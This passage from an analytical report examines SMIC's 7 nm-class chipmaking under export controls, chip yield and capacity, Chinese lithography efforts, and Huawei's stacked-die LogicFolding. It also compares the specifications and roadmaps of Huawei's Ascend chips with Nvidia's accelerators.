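Only the densest layers need multiple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC used quadruple patterning for the fins and the lowest layer of wiring, and double patterning for the next two layers, whose pitches are 38 and 40 nm. Higher up, the pitch widens to 80 nm or more and one exposure is enough. TSMC's comparable process, N6, needs at most double patterning in the layers they examined. SMIC's 32.5 nm wiring pitch is also tighter than the 36 nm in chips from Intel's far more advanced 18A process, but Ahmad and Wagner call this comparison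 cherry-picked, because one layer of short local wires is weak evidence about a whole process.

Every round of multiplication adds a coating, an etch, a cleaning and an inspection, and every cut adds a mask and an exposure. Exposure time matters because lithography machines are among the most expensive tools in the factory and SMIC can't freely buy more. If a layer takes three exposures instead of one, the same machine finishes a third as many wafers of that layer. Each step can also ruin dies. If every added step ruined one die in 500, 50 added steps would ruin almost a tenth of the dies. Working chips also contain small errors. In the Kirin 9030, the finest wires alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm, and their trenches are more distorted than those in the layers above.

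### From N+2 to N+4

SMIC names its advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, counting onwards from its 14 nm process, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026). heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that N+2, which SMIC used to make the Kirin 9000S, is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7. N+3 followed in the Kirin 9030 in late 2025.

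Ahmad and Wagner calculated the density of N+3 from the areas of two standard building blocks, a simple logic gate (weighted at 60 per cent) and a larger circuit that stores one bit (40 per cent). They arrived at 113.4 MTr/mm², slightly more than the 107.7 of TSMC's N6. N+3's cells are 9.5 per cent smaller in each direction than N+2's, which implies a density of about 93 for N+2. SMIC hasn't published a roadmap, so their figures for N+4 and N+5 are projections of what it could do with DUV.

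| Process | Density (MTr/mm²) | First use | Closest TSMC process |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | about 93 | Kirin 9000S, 2023 | N7, 2018 |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | Kirin 9030, 2025 | N6, 2020 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 138 | Ascend 970, late 2028 | N5, 2020 |
| SMIC N+5 (projected) | 164 | unknown | between N5 and N3P |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Nvidia Rubin, 2026 | |

N+2 and N+3 each came about five years after the TSMC process they match in density, which agrees with ITIF's estimate of the manufacturing lag. The lag looks longer for N+4, which Epoch AI expects to reach AI chips with the Ascend 970 in late 2028, eight years after Huawei sold a phone chip made on TSMC's N5. Epoch AI also expects TSMC's density lead to stay at about two to one through 2030. The lag can grow while the ratio stays the same because TSMC's density now improves slowly, so a twofold lead represents more years of work than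 it used to.

SMIC achieved most of N+3's density gain without finer lithography. The process uses only two fins per transistor, places the electrical contact directly above the transistor instead of beside it, and leaves a narrower gap between neighbouring cells. Intel and TSMC used the same techniques, but a foundry can use each only once. For N+4, SMIC would probably have to move at least one more wiring layer from double to quadruple patterning. N+5 would require running the power supply through the back of the wafer, which adds several difficult new steps. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer and cost more than N+3 did, and to leave less margin for error.

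TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* places N+3 well short of commercial 5 nm processes, and phone tests suggest a larger gap in energy use than in density. The fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 W, while one of Apple's small low-power cores does 20 per cent more integer work on 1 W. Part of that difference comes from Apple's core design, and much of the rest from TSMC's newer processes, which need less voltage to reach the same speed.

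### Yield

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders have to estimate them. The simplest model assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a die:

yield = e^(−defect density × area)

Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that a 137 mm² phone chip yields 70 per cent. Solving for the defect density gives

−ln(0.70) / 137 = 0.0026 per mm²

or about one defect for every 384 mm² of silicon. An 800 mm² die would then catch about two defects on average, and its yield would be

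e^(−0.0026 × 800) ≈ 12 per cent

At the same defect density, 70 per cent of the phone chips would work, but only 12 per cent of the large dies. At most 88 large dies fit on a wafer, so about 11 would work. Better process control helps large dies most. Halving the defect density would raise the phone chip's yield to 84 per cent and the large die's to 35 per cent.

A die of about 400 mm², the size Huawei chose for the Ascend 950, would yield 35 per cent at the original defect density. If 150 dies fit on a wafer, about 53 would work, enough for 26 two-die packages before any packaging losses. With half the defects, the same wafer would supply 44 packages. For a foundry that can't easily buy more machines, improving yield is therefore the cheapest way to add capacity.

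The model understates how many chips Huawei can sell. An AI chip has many identical cores, and Huawei can switch off a broken core and still sell the chip, as CSET suspected it did with the Ascend 910B. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its newest AI chips had risen to nearly 40 per cent, from about 20 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI's example implies a yield of 18 per cent for the Ascend 910C's dies, which measure about 665 mm². Defects would have to fall by about half for the yield to reach 40 per cent. SMIC may have improved that much, or the higher figure may include partly disabled dies or dies that TSMC made.

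### Capacity

James reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that the company told customers to expect higher prices. Third-quarter revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, 90.8 per cent of it from China, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*. These figures show that Chinese customers have few alternatives, but not how many 7 nm-class wafers SMIC can process, because they cover the whole company, which also makes large numbers of simpler chips on older processes. Ma's examples of strong AI-related demand are mostly these simpler chips, including memory controllers.

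Demand for those wafers exceeds supply. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate limit on Chinese AI chips than designers' skill. Epoch AI considers memory the tighter limit for Huawei in 2026, but adds that SMIC's wafers could become the tighter limit if Huawei paired each gigabyte of memory with more logic. Any new capacity may come partly from other companies. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to the rival foundry group Hua Hong. Such licensing would make sanctions aimed at SMIC alone less effective.

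### What the equipment controls left open

In October 2022 the US government began to require licences for tools bound for Chinese factories that make advanced logic or memory chips, and barred Americans from supporting those factories without permission. American rules alone couldn't cut off China's supply of tools, since ASML is Dutch and several other important toolmakers are Japanese. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same in September 2023 for ASML's newer immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and its successors. ASML already couldn't sell EUV machines to China because the Dutch government hadn't granted it a licence.

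These rules left SMIC a workable route to 7 nm. TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips with DUV alone, and Chinese factories could still order ASML's slightly older NXT:1980i. The United States restricted that model for advanced Chinese factories in October 2023, and the Dutch government added its own licence requirement in September 2024. Chinese buyers stocked up in the meantime, accounting for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in early 2024. By the first half of 2026, China's share of ASML's total sales had fallen to roughly 16 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

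Machines that SMIC bought before the rules changed can still print wafers as long as someone maintains them, so servicing is the largest remaining gap in the export controls. A bill in the US Congress would stop ASML from selling to or servicing a list of Chinese firms that includes SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. Such a law would probably hurt SMIC sooner than another ban on new machines would, because multiple patterning puts more wear on its existing machines and depends on their precise alignment.

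The controls haven't stopped SMIC, but N+3 gives some idea of how much they have held it back. TSMC reached about the same density five years earlier with simpler patterning, and could then move to finer processes with EUV. SMIC is close to the limit of what it can make with DUV.

### Chinese lithography machines

The controls have also given Chinese toolmakers customers they would have struggled to win before, because a foundry that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its yield on an untried machine. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, cites a Financial Times report that Huawei now invests across the lithography supply chain and helps suppliers get their machines into Chinese factories, including SMIC's. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, calls this "a project management role in China's DUV push".

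SMEE's 28 nm machine is no longer the most prominent of these projects. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) describes several rivals in Shanghai. One of them, Yuliangsheng, helped develop an immersion DUV machine that SMIC is testing and Huawei is trying on its own production lines. Tom's Hardware compares it with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from the late 2000s, and says SMIC has more likely reached first test patterns than working chips. The plan is to bring domestic immersion machines into production lines from 2027.

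The Yuliangsheng machine isn't wholly Chinese either. According to the Financial Times, its projection lenses come from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both claims are right, the machine's makers can't openly reorder the lenses.

In July 2026, news outlets reported that mass production of the Chinese machines had begun. The Straits Times says Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group leads the effort. Tom's Hardware gives targets of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. ASML ships more than 100 immersion machines a year. Twenty Chinese machines could still help by handling the less demanding layers of a chip, which would free SMIC's ASML machines for the layers that need multiple patterning. It is unknown whether the Chinese machines work reliably in a factory. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang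 University in Seoul, recalls the excitement over an earlier Chinese DUV machine but has yet to hear of its use in mass production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

EUV is much further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine earlier that year, with help from former ASML engineers. The machine generated EUV light but hadn't produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

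In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15 W EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the company claims 90 per cent of the components are Chinese and that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML's machines became practical for mass production at about 250 W. Exposure time is inversely proportional to power, so a 15 W source would take almost 17 times as long as a 250 W source to expose each wafer. The source also has to run steadily for months, and a complete machine needs mirrors and a wafer stage of extreme precision.

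Experts interviewed by Jo doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. They think prototypes may be publicised for other reasons, such as to press Washington to relax its controls or to show the state a return on its money. Epoch AI expects no Chinese machine to matter until after 2030. Outsiders may underestimate a secretive programme, but the 2028 target was only for working chips, and ASML needed many years to get from prototypes to routine production.

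### How LogicFolding works

In May 2026, Huawei proposed a different measure of progress, which it calls the Tau Scaling Law. Tau (τ) is the time a system spends moving and processing data. If SMIC can't make transistors much smaller, Huawei can still save time by moving them closer together. Huawei's main method, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face.

The connections between stacked logic dies have to be extremely fine. The dies in a stack of HBM connect through solder bumps, which are too large and too far apart to split a processor core between two dies. Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, aligns the copper pads on one with those on the other, and presses and heats them until the copper fuses. The connections can then be so dense that signals cross between the dies almost as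 they would between two layers of wiring. According to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, once the pads are as closely spaced as a die's topmost wires, designers can divide a circuit cell by cell instead of moving whole blocks.

Folding puts more transistors above each square millimetre of the package and shortens wires. A signal that had to cross several millimetres of a flat die may need to travel only a short distance to the layer above. Shorter wires need fewer repeaters, which are small amplifiers that use power and take up space. Reducing wire length can also raise the clock speed, because a chip can run only as fast as its slowest path.

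For AI chips there is a further problem, which Huawei calls the N²-versus-N dilemma. Arithmetic units fill the area of a die, but the connections to memory and to other chips leave through its edges. For a square die of width w,

area = w² and edge length = 4w

Doubling a die's width allows four times as much arithmetic but only twice as many connections along its edge, so each arithmetic unit gets half as much data. Stacking logic on logic makes this worse, since a second layer doubles the arithmetic without lengthening the edge. Huawei proposes bonding memory directly above or below the logic and connecting the two across the whole face of the die, so that the number of connections also grows with area. This would help AI chips more than extra logic alone, at least for work already limited by memory bandwidth.

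### The first folded chip

The first product with stacked logic is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in October 2026. Huawei reports a density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 54 per cent more than the Kirin 9030 Pro's 155 million. It also reports a 13 per cent higher peak clock speed and says the fastest processor cores use 41 per cent less power at equal performance. The graphics unit uses 58 per cent less and the AI unit 66 per cent less, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first independent photographs of the chip.

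Huawei's density figure of 238 for its new chip is not directly comparable with the 224 of TSMC's N3P, because Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but only the area of one. Huawei's figure for the unstacked Kirin 9030 Pro is also higher than Ahmad and Wagner's, at 155 against 113. Scaling 238 by the same ratio gives about 174. Ahmad and Wagner apply Huawei's stacked method to an AMD chip due in 2026 and get 460, well above Huawei's target for 2031.

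The photographs, by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights, show two dies of 120.65 mm² each. Together they contain 241 mm² of silicon, about twice as much as the Kirin 9030S, whose single die measures 122 mm². Divided across both layers, Huawei's figure comes to 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon, less than the earlier chip's 155 million. SMIC's process hasn't become denser, and Huawei has added transistors by using more silicon.

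The teardowns also raise doubts about how much logic Huawei has folded. One die holds the processor cores, and the other holds mostly cache, the fast memory close to the cores, along with input and output circuits (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). An analyst cited by 凤凰网 thinks that SMIC made the logic die on N+3 and the cache die on the older N+2. The technology reviewers at Geekerwan compare the arrangement to AMD's 3D V-Cache (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*), a stacked-cache design that AMD has sold in processors since 2022. Before the chip appeared, Ahmad and Wagner had distinguished LogicFolding from V-Cache because LogicFolding would split a single logic block across two dies. Epoch AI lists the 2026 chip as only partly folded.

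The chip is still a real advance. Geekerwan's results impressed Bùi, and Bernstein calls the chip an underestimated breakthrough that cuts Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three. Downing, citing Bloomberg, writes that Qualcomm, which has full access to TSMC, will license the patents behind LogicFolding. But some of the power saving probably comes from the larger cache and the extra silicon, which let the chip do the same work at a lower clock speed.

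Production may also be difficult. The cheaper Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro use unstacked chips, and only the Pro Max, which costs 9,499 yuan, and some more exclusive versions use the folded chip. Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, gives this line-up without explaining it, but the analyst cited by 凤凰网 takes it as a sign that too few finished packages work.

### Why AI chips must wait until 2030

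Huawei plans to stack logic in several more generations of phone chips before it tries the technique in an AI chip. The first AI chip to use it will be the Ascend 990, around 2030, after four Ascend generations without it. Much of the delay is due to yield. A two-layer chip works only if both dies work, so if the dies aren't tested before bonding, the yield of the pair is the single-die yield squared. The table uses Epoch AI's illustrative defect density and leaves out losses from bonding.

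| Die area (mm²) | Yield of one die | Yield of an untested pair | Working stacks from 100 untested dies | Working stacks from 100 dies, tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 70% | 49% | 24 | 35 |
| 400 | 35% | 12% | 6 | 18 |
| 800 | 12% | 1.6% | 1 | 6 |

Two phone dies make a working pair about half the time, while two of the largest AI dies do so less than 2 per cent of the time. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones avoids most of this waste, as the last column shows, but requires a machine that places individual dies on a wafer (die-to-wafer bonding). Two whole wafers bonded face to face are easier to align finely, but each die is joined to whichever die lies opposite, even if one is faulty. According to Epoch AI, LogicFolding depends mostly on this wafer-to-wafer method.

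Heat is another obstacle. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 W, while an Ascend draws hundreds, and in a stack one layer's heat has to escape through the other. Large dies also warp more as they heat up, which strains the bond. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in mass production, but its flash memory runs cool and tolerates defects. Phones are a sensible product to learn on because Huawei sells tens of millions of them, which gives its partners many chances to find and fix faults.

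China can buy most of the machines for this work. Epoch AI finds that the equipment controls don't cover wafer-to-wafer bonders from the Austrian company EV Group, die-to-wafer bonders from the Dutch company Besi, or most tools for aligning and inspecting the bond. American suppliers still need a licence to sell to Huawei or SMIC, because both are on the Entity List. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter, though Besi doesn't reveal who bought the machines or for what. The Chinese toolmaker Naura presented its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

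The controls do cover the tools that fill through-silicon vias with metal, and some of those that etch them. These vias are vertical wires that pass through a die, and a stack of three or more layers needs many of them. The planned density on Huawei's roadmap jumps from 292 to 400 MTr/mm² around 2031. Two layers at the Kirin 9030 Pro's density could hold at most 310, so Huawei will need a third layer, a denser process or both, and the restriction would matter most then. Even at 400 MTr/mm², the chip would match the density of a flat 1.4 nm-class die but not its power use, yield or cost.

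Nvidia plans to stack logic sooner. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly use stacked dies on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, A16. Epoch AI calculates that if both layers use A16, the density would exceed 500 MTr/mm², compared with 137 for an unstacked Ascend on SMIC's N+4. Nvidia's density advantage would then grow from a factor of two to nearly four. Huawei could bring it back to about two when it stacks its own AI chips two years later, if Nvidia hasn't added a third layer by then.

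## Huawei's Ascend 950 compared with Nvidia's chips

The Ascend 950, Huawei's current AI chip, has two dies side by side in the package, made with SMIC's N+3 process and without stacked logic. Huawei sells the chip in two versions with different memory. The 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems, such as those that pick products in an online shop. The 950DT is for decode and training. The table compares them with their predecessor, the Ascend 910C, and three Nvidia chips. Speeds are dense peak rates in PFLOPS (1 PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS).

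| Chip | First shipped | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | none (0.78 in FP16) | none | 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | due late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.98 | none | 15,800 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 |
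| Nvidia Rubin | due second half of 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 140,000 | 288 | 22 |

The 950's speeds come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech in which Huawei's Eric Xu set out the company's plans for the next three years. Xu also gave a speed of 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, or 0.78 PFLOPS per chip. For Rubin, Nvidia advertises both the 35 PFLOPS in the table, which fits Epoch AI's comparisons, and 50 PFLOPS in FP4 inference.

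The two versions of the 950, the 950PR and the 950DT, have the same logic dies. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as a low-cost HBM of its own design, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR has half the bandwidth of the 910C. It is more like Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with the same FP4 speed and bandwidth, than the B300. The 950DT also comes in a version with only 96 GB of memory but the same bandwidth, and Epoch AI assumes that the units shipping in 2026 are this version.

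The 950PR entered mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as Xu had promised. Huawei planned to start renting out clusters of 950s over the internet on 30 September in China and on 30 November abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off a wider launch of its AI chips outside China.

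### Why the 950 has smaller dies and a lower TPP

Huawei shrank its logic dies from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950, probably to improve yield at SMIC. It could use the larger dies in the 910C partly because TSMC made many of them. TSMC produced nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 despite the export controls, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Epoch AI writes that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo.

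With smaller dies, Huawei gets a weaker chip but more computing power from each wafer. At the defect density that Epoch AI uses for illustration, a wafer supplies enough working 400 mm² dies for 26 packages. The same wafer would hold about 90 dies of 665 mm², of which 16 would work, enough for eight packages. Multiplying by TPP gives

910C: 8 × 12,500 = 100,000 per wafer

950: 26 × 8,000 = 208,000 per wafer

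The true ratio is probably smaller, because Huawei can switch off broken cores and still sell the chip. But with few wafers and no access to TSMC, Huawei has good reason to choose the smaller die.

The lower TPP follows almost entirely from this choice. The area of logic silicon fell by 40 per cent and TPP by 36 per cent, so TPP per square millimetre barely changed. N+3 is about a fifth denser than the process before it, and Huawei seems to have used most of the extra transistors for purposes other than raising TPP. Xu lists more vector processing and finer access to memory, in blocks of 128 bytes instead of 512. CSET had suspected that weak vector processing held back the original Ascend 910. The 950 also has circuits for SIMT, the style of parallel programming on which Nvidia's CUDA software is built. Earlier Ascends were hard to program because they lacked these circuits.

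McGuire calls the lower TPP an apparent regression and suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make powerful AI chips in quantity. The smaller dies fit that explanation. However, TPP overstates the regression for many customers because it doesn't count the benefit of doing useful work with shorter numbers. A customer with an FP8 model gets 1 PFLOPS from the 950, against 0.78 from the 910C, which has to use FP16. In FP4, the 950 is more than twice as fast as the 910C. Customers who need FP16 probably get a slower chip, since the 950 would reach only about 0.5 PFLOPS if its speed halves each time the number length doubles.

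### The gap measured four ways

In FP4, the B300 performs 6.75 times as many operations per second as the 950 (13.5 / 2). About a factor of two comes from area, because Nvidia's package has two dies close to the 850 mm² limit. The rest comes from TSMC's denser process, clock speed, power and design, including Nvidia's choice to favour FP4. The B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while the 950 is only twice as fast, so in FP8 the B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950. The FP4 ratio is the one to use for running models compressed to 4 bits, and the FP8 ratio is better for most training.

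Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by four years, based on a comparison with the H100 of 2022. At 1 PFLOPS in FP8, the 950 has about half the H100's speed, so by that measure it is more than four years behind. The 950's TPP of 8,000 lies between that of the A100 from 2020 (about 5,000) and that of the H100 (15,800), which makes the lag four to six years. But the 950 supports FP4, which the H100 doesn't, and it is as fast in FP4 as the H100 is in FP8. The 950DT also has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100. Four years is therefore a reasonable summary for the whole chip, though it understates the lag in FP8.

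Buyers also care about price. Huawei hasn't published one for the 950DT, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000, and about $40,000 for the B300. On those prices,

B300: 13,500 TFLOPS / $40,000 = 0.34 TFLOPS per dollar

950DT: 2,000 TFLOPS / $20,000 = 0.10 TFLOPS per dollar

Nvidia's chip offers about 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT. If the 950DT sold for $30,000, the ratio would be about five. Huawei would have to sell it for less than $6,000 to match Nvidia's chip on this measure.

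The fourth measure, bandwidth per dollar, shows no gap at all:

B300: 8,000 GB/s / $40,000 = 0.2 GB/s per dollar

950DT: 4,000 GB/s / $20,000 = 0.2 GB/s per dollar

This tie depends on the assumed price as much as the previous result does. Neither calculation includes electricity or the extra servers and cables needed for a larger number of weaker chips.

Arithmetic speed matters most for prefill and training, while bandwidth matters most for decode. The next table shows how long each chip would take, at its peak rate, to process a 2,000-token prompt and then to write each token of the answer. It assumes the 70-billion-parameter model from the introduction, stored in FP8 and serving one user.

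| Chip | Prompt of 2,000 tokens (ms) | Each token of the answer (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 280 | 44 |
| Ascend 950DT | 280 | 17.5 |
| H100 | 141 | 21 |
| B300 | 62 | 8.8 |
| Rubin | 16 | 3.2 |

The 950DT takes twice as long as the B300 to generate a token (decode) but 4.5 times as long to process the prompt (prefill). Two 950DTs match one B300 in total bandwidth and assumed price, so a company that mainly needs decode could consider them. For prefill or training, it would need four or five to match one B300, and the chips would lose some time exchanging data. The 950PR is as fast as the 950DT at prefill but much slower at decode, which is why Huawei sells it for prefill.

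All these figures are theoretical peaks, and the real gap is probably wider. McGuire reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found the 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as the H100, although the 910C's TPP is about 80 per cent as high. If the 950 fell short by the same proportion, it would deliver 38 per cent of an H100's performance rather than half, and the B300 would be nine times as fast in FP4 rather than 6.75 times. The 950's easier programming may help it come closer to its theoretical peak than the 910C did.

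Other Chinese designers sell AI chips, but none is clearly ahead of Huawei on published specifications. McGuire puts Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 80 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's A100. That would be about 250 TFLOPS in FP16, a third of the 910C's speed. Alibaba's PPU, which Chinese state television showed in September 2025, has 96 GB of an older type of HBM. Moore Threads advertises up to 1 PFLOPS in FP8 for its MTT S5000, the same as the 950, with 80 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. Biren's highest published figure is still 1,024 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic for the BR100, which it designed for TSMC to manufacture.

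### Forecasts of a widening gap

In December 2025, McGuire compared the two companies' published roadmaps by TPP. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and McGuire expected it to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's roadmap had no chip better than Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, until the end of 2027. McGuire therefore argued that export controls were working and that Washington should keep them.

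Epoch AI arrives at almost the same number, a factor of about 17.5 by 2027, which matches the ratio of Rubin's 35 PFLOPS in FP4 to the 950's 2. The agreement is partly a coincidence. Huawei's best chip by TPP before the 960 is the older 910C, at 12,500, and seventeen times that is about 210,000. Rubin's TPP is 200,000 at the 50 PFLOPS that Nvidia advertised when McGuire was writing, but 140,000 at 35 PFLOPS, or about eleven times the 910C's. The gap is still forecast to widen if one uses the lower figure, but its size depends a good deal on which of Nvidia's two figures one chooses.

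Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. In the roadmap Xu presented, the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip from late 2024, was the 970, due in late 2028. The lag would then be four years, as it is now. Huawei planned to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, but SMIC's next process would fit only about 20 per cent more transistors into each square millimetre. Epoch AI concluded that most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which make production harder.

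### The accelerated roadmap of September 2026

On 17 September 2026, Huawei moved up the launch of the Ascend 960, which Xu had promised for the fourth quarter of 2027. Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao (also known as David Wang), announced that the 960DT would appear in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The investor news service CFi.CN repeated the new dates in mid-November in *昇腾960超节点提前量产 芯模协同加速国产AI算力突围* (2026).

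芯智讯's *昇腾960芯片将提前至明年一季度发布 性能翻倍提升* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, gives the specifications. The 960DT keeps the planned 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 in FP4, but its 288 GB of memory is faster than planned, at 9.6 TB/s. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) notes that this is 2.4 times the 950DT's bandwidth. For the 970, still due in 2028, Huawei has lowered the FP8 target from the 4 PFLOPS Xu had planned to 3.6 and raised the FP4 target from 8 to 14. A new chip, the 980, is due in 2029 and is meant to double the 970's speed in both formats.

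Sources disagree about the 960PR's FP4 performance. 芯智讯 gives 4 PFLOPS, while Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports double what Huawei had led people to expect, which implies 8 PFLOPS. The higher figure is more likely because Huawei now rates a cluster of 15,488 chips at 120 EFLOPS, or about 7.7 PFLOPS per chip. Xu had given 60 EFLOPS in FP4 for a system of the same size. The 970 and 980 also run about four times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, as would a 960PR with 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 8 in FP4.

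The next table shows the gap recalculated from the new roadmap. The 2028 comparison uses Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's successor to Rubin. Epoch AI's central estimate of its speed is 38 PFLOPS in FP4, and its FP8 speed is assumed to be half that.

| Huawei chip | Due | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Nvidia chip | Gap in FP8 | Gap in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 2 | Rubin | 17.5 | 17.5 |
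| 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | Rubin | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | Rubin Ultra | 5.3 | 2.7 |

If both companies keep to these plans, the per-chip gap will peak around the turn of 2027 and then narrow, contrary to both forecasts. A 960PR with 8 PFLOPS would cut the FP4 gap to 4.4 times by late 2027, though its memory bandwidth of 2.4 TB/s would limit it mostly to prefill. The table is probably too favourable to Huawei for 2028. Epoch AI thinks Rubin Ultra could be up to twice as fast as Rubin, which would raise the FP4 gap to five times. Nvidia's stacked Feynman generation is also due in 2028, but Nvidia has not yet published the figures needed for a comparison.

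Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in years changes less than the performance ratios do. The 970 would match the B300's FP4 speed three years after Nvidia shipped it, but in FP8 it would be slower than the B200, more than three years after that chip appeared. The 960DT would reach the H100's FP8 speed in early 2027, a little over four years after the H100. Memory bandwidth is the exception, because the 960DT would pass the 8 TB/s of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after about two years. This depends on Huawei obtaining such fast memory in time, and Chinese HBM is currently about two generations behind the best.

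Epoch AI has hardly changed its view. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarised its report a week after Huawei's announcement and took the new roadmap into account. They describe a sevenfold improvement over two generations but still expect Huawei to be about four years behind in 2030. The sevenfold improvement is in FP4 speed from the 950 to the 970, while FP8 speed improves only 3.6 times. Somala and Bye think Huawei is moving in the same direction as leading AI developers, so the emphasis on FP4 is sensible, but customers whose models need more precision will gain much less from it.

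Huawei's dates are somewhat more credible because the 950PR arrived when the company had said it would. e-works' *智启新未来，打造智能世界的硅基黑土地*, which carries Huawei's announcement, says only that the 960DT will be "ready" in the first quarter of 2027, which may not mean that customers can buy it in volume by then. The first large systems built around the 960 are due in the second and third quarters. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, adds that some of the announced numbers still need a data sheet to back them up.

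### Huawei's own account, and the case for a smaller gap

Huawei doesn't claim to have matched Nvidia chip for chip. In the 2025 speech, Xu repeated an earlier admission that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time". Huawei's answer was to use the processes it could get and join many chips into one machine. At the 2026 event, the company also conceded that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) nevertheless describes a plan to replace Nvidia in China and compete with it abroad.

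Some people consider Huawei more competitive than the specifications suggest. According to McGuire, concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor was one reason the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales to China. Chinese brokerage reports summarised by CFi.CN accept that a single Ascend is weaker but argue that Huawei's large systems make up for it. They cite a 2.75-fold increase in the share of peak arithmetic that chips use during training, and DeepSeek's plan to train its V5 model on Ascends.

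A customer's plan to train a model on the chips shows that it expects them to be usable, not that they are as fast as Nvidia's. According to e-works, the 2.75 figure comes from Huawei's simulation of a 100,000-chip cluster. The simulation compares a cluster built from systems of about 4,000 closely linked chips with one built from ordinary eight-chip servers. Nvidia's customers already use systems that closely link 72 chips, so Huawei's advantage over those systems would have to be smaller than over eight-chip servers.

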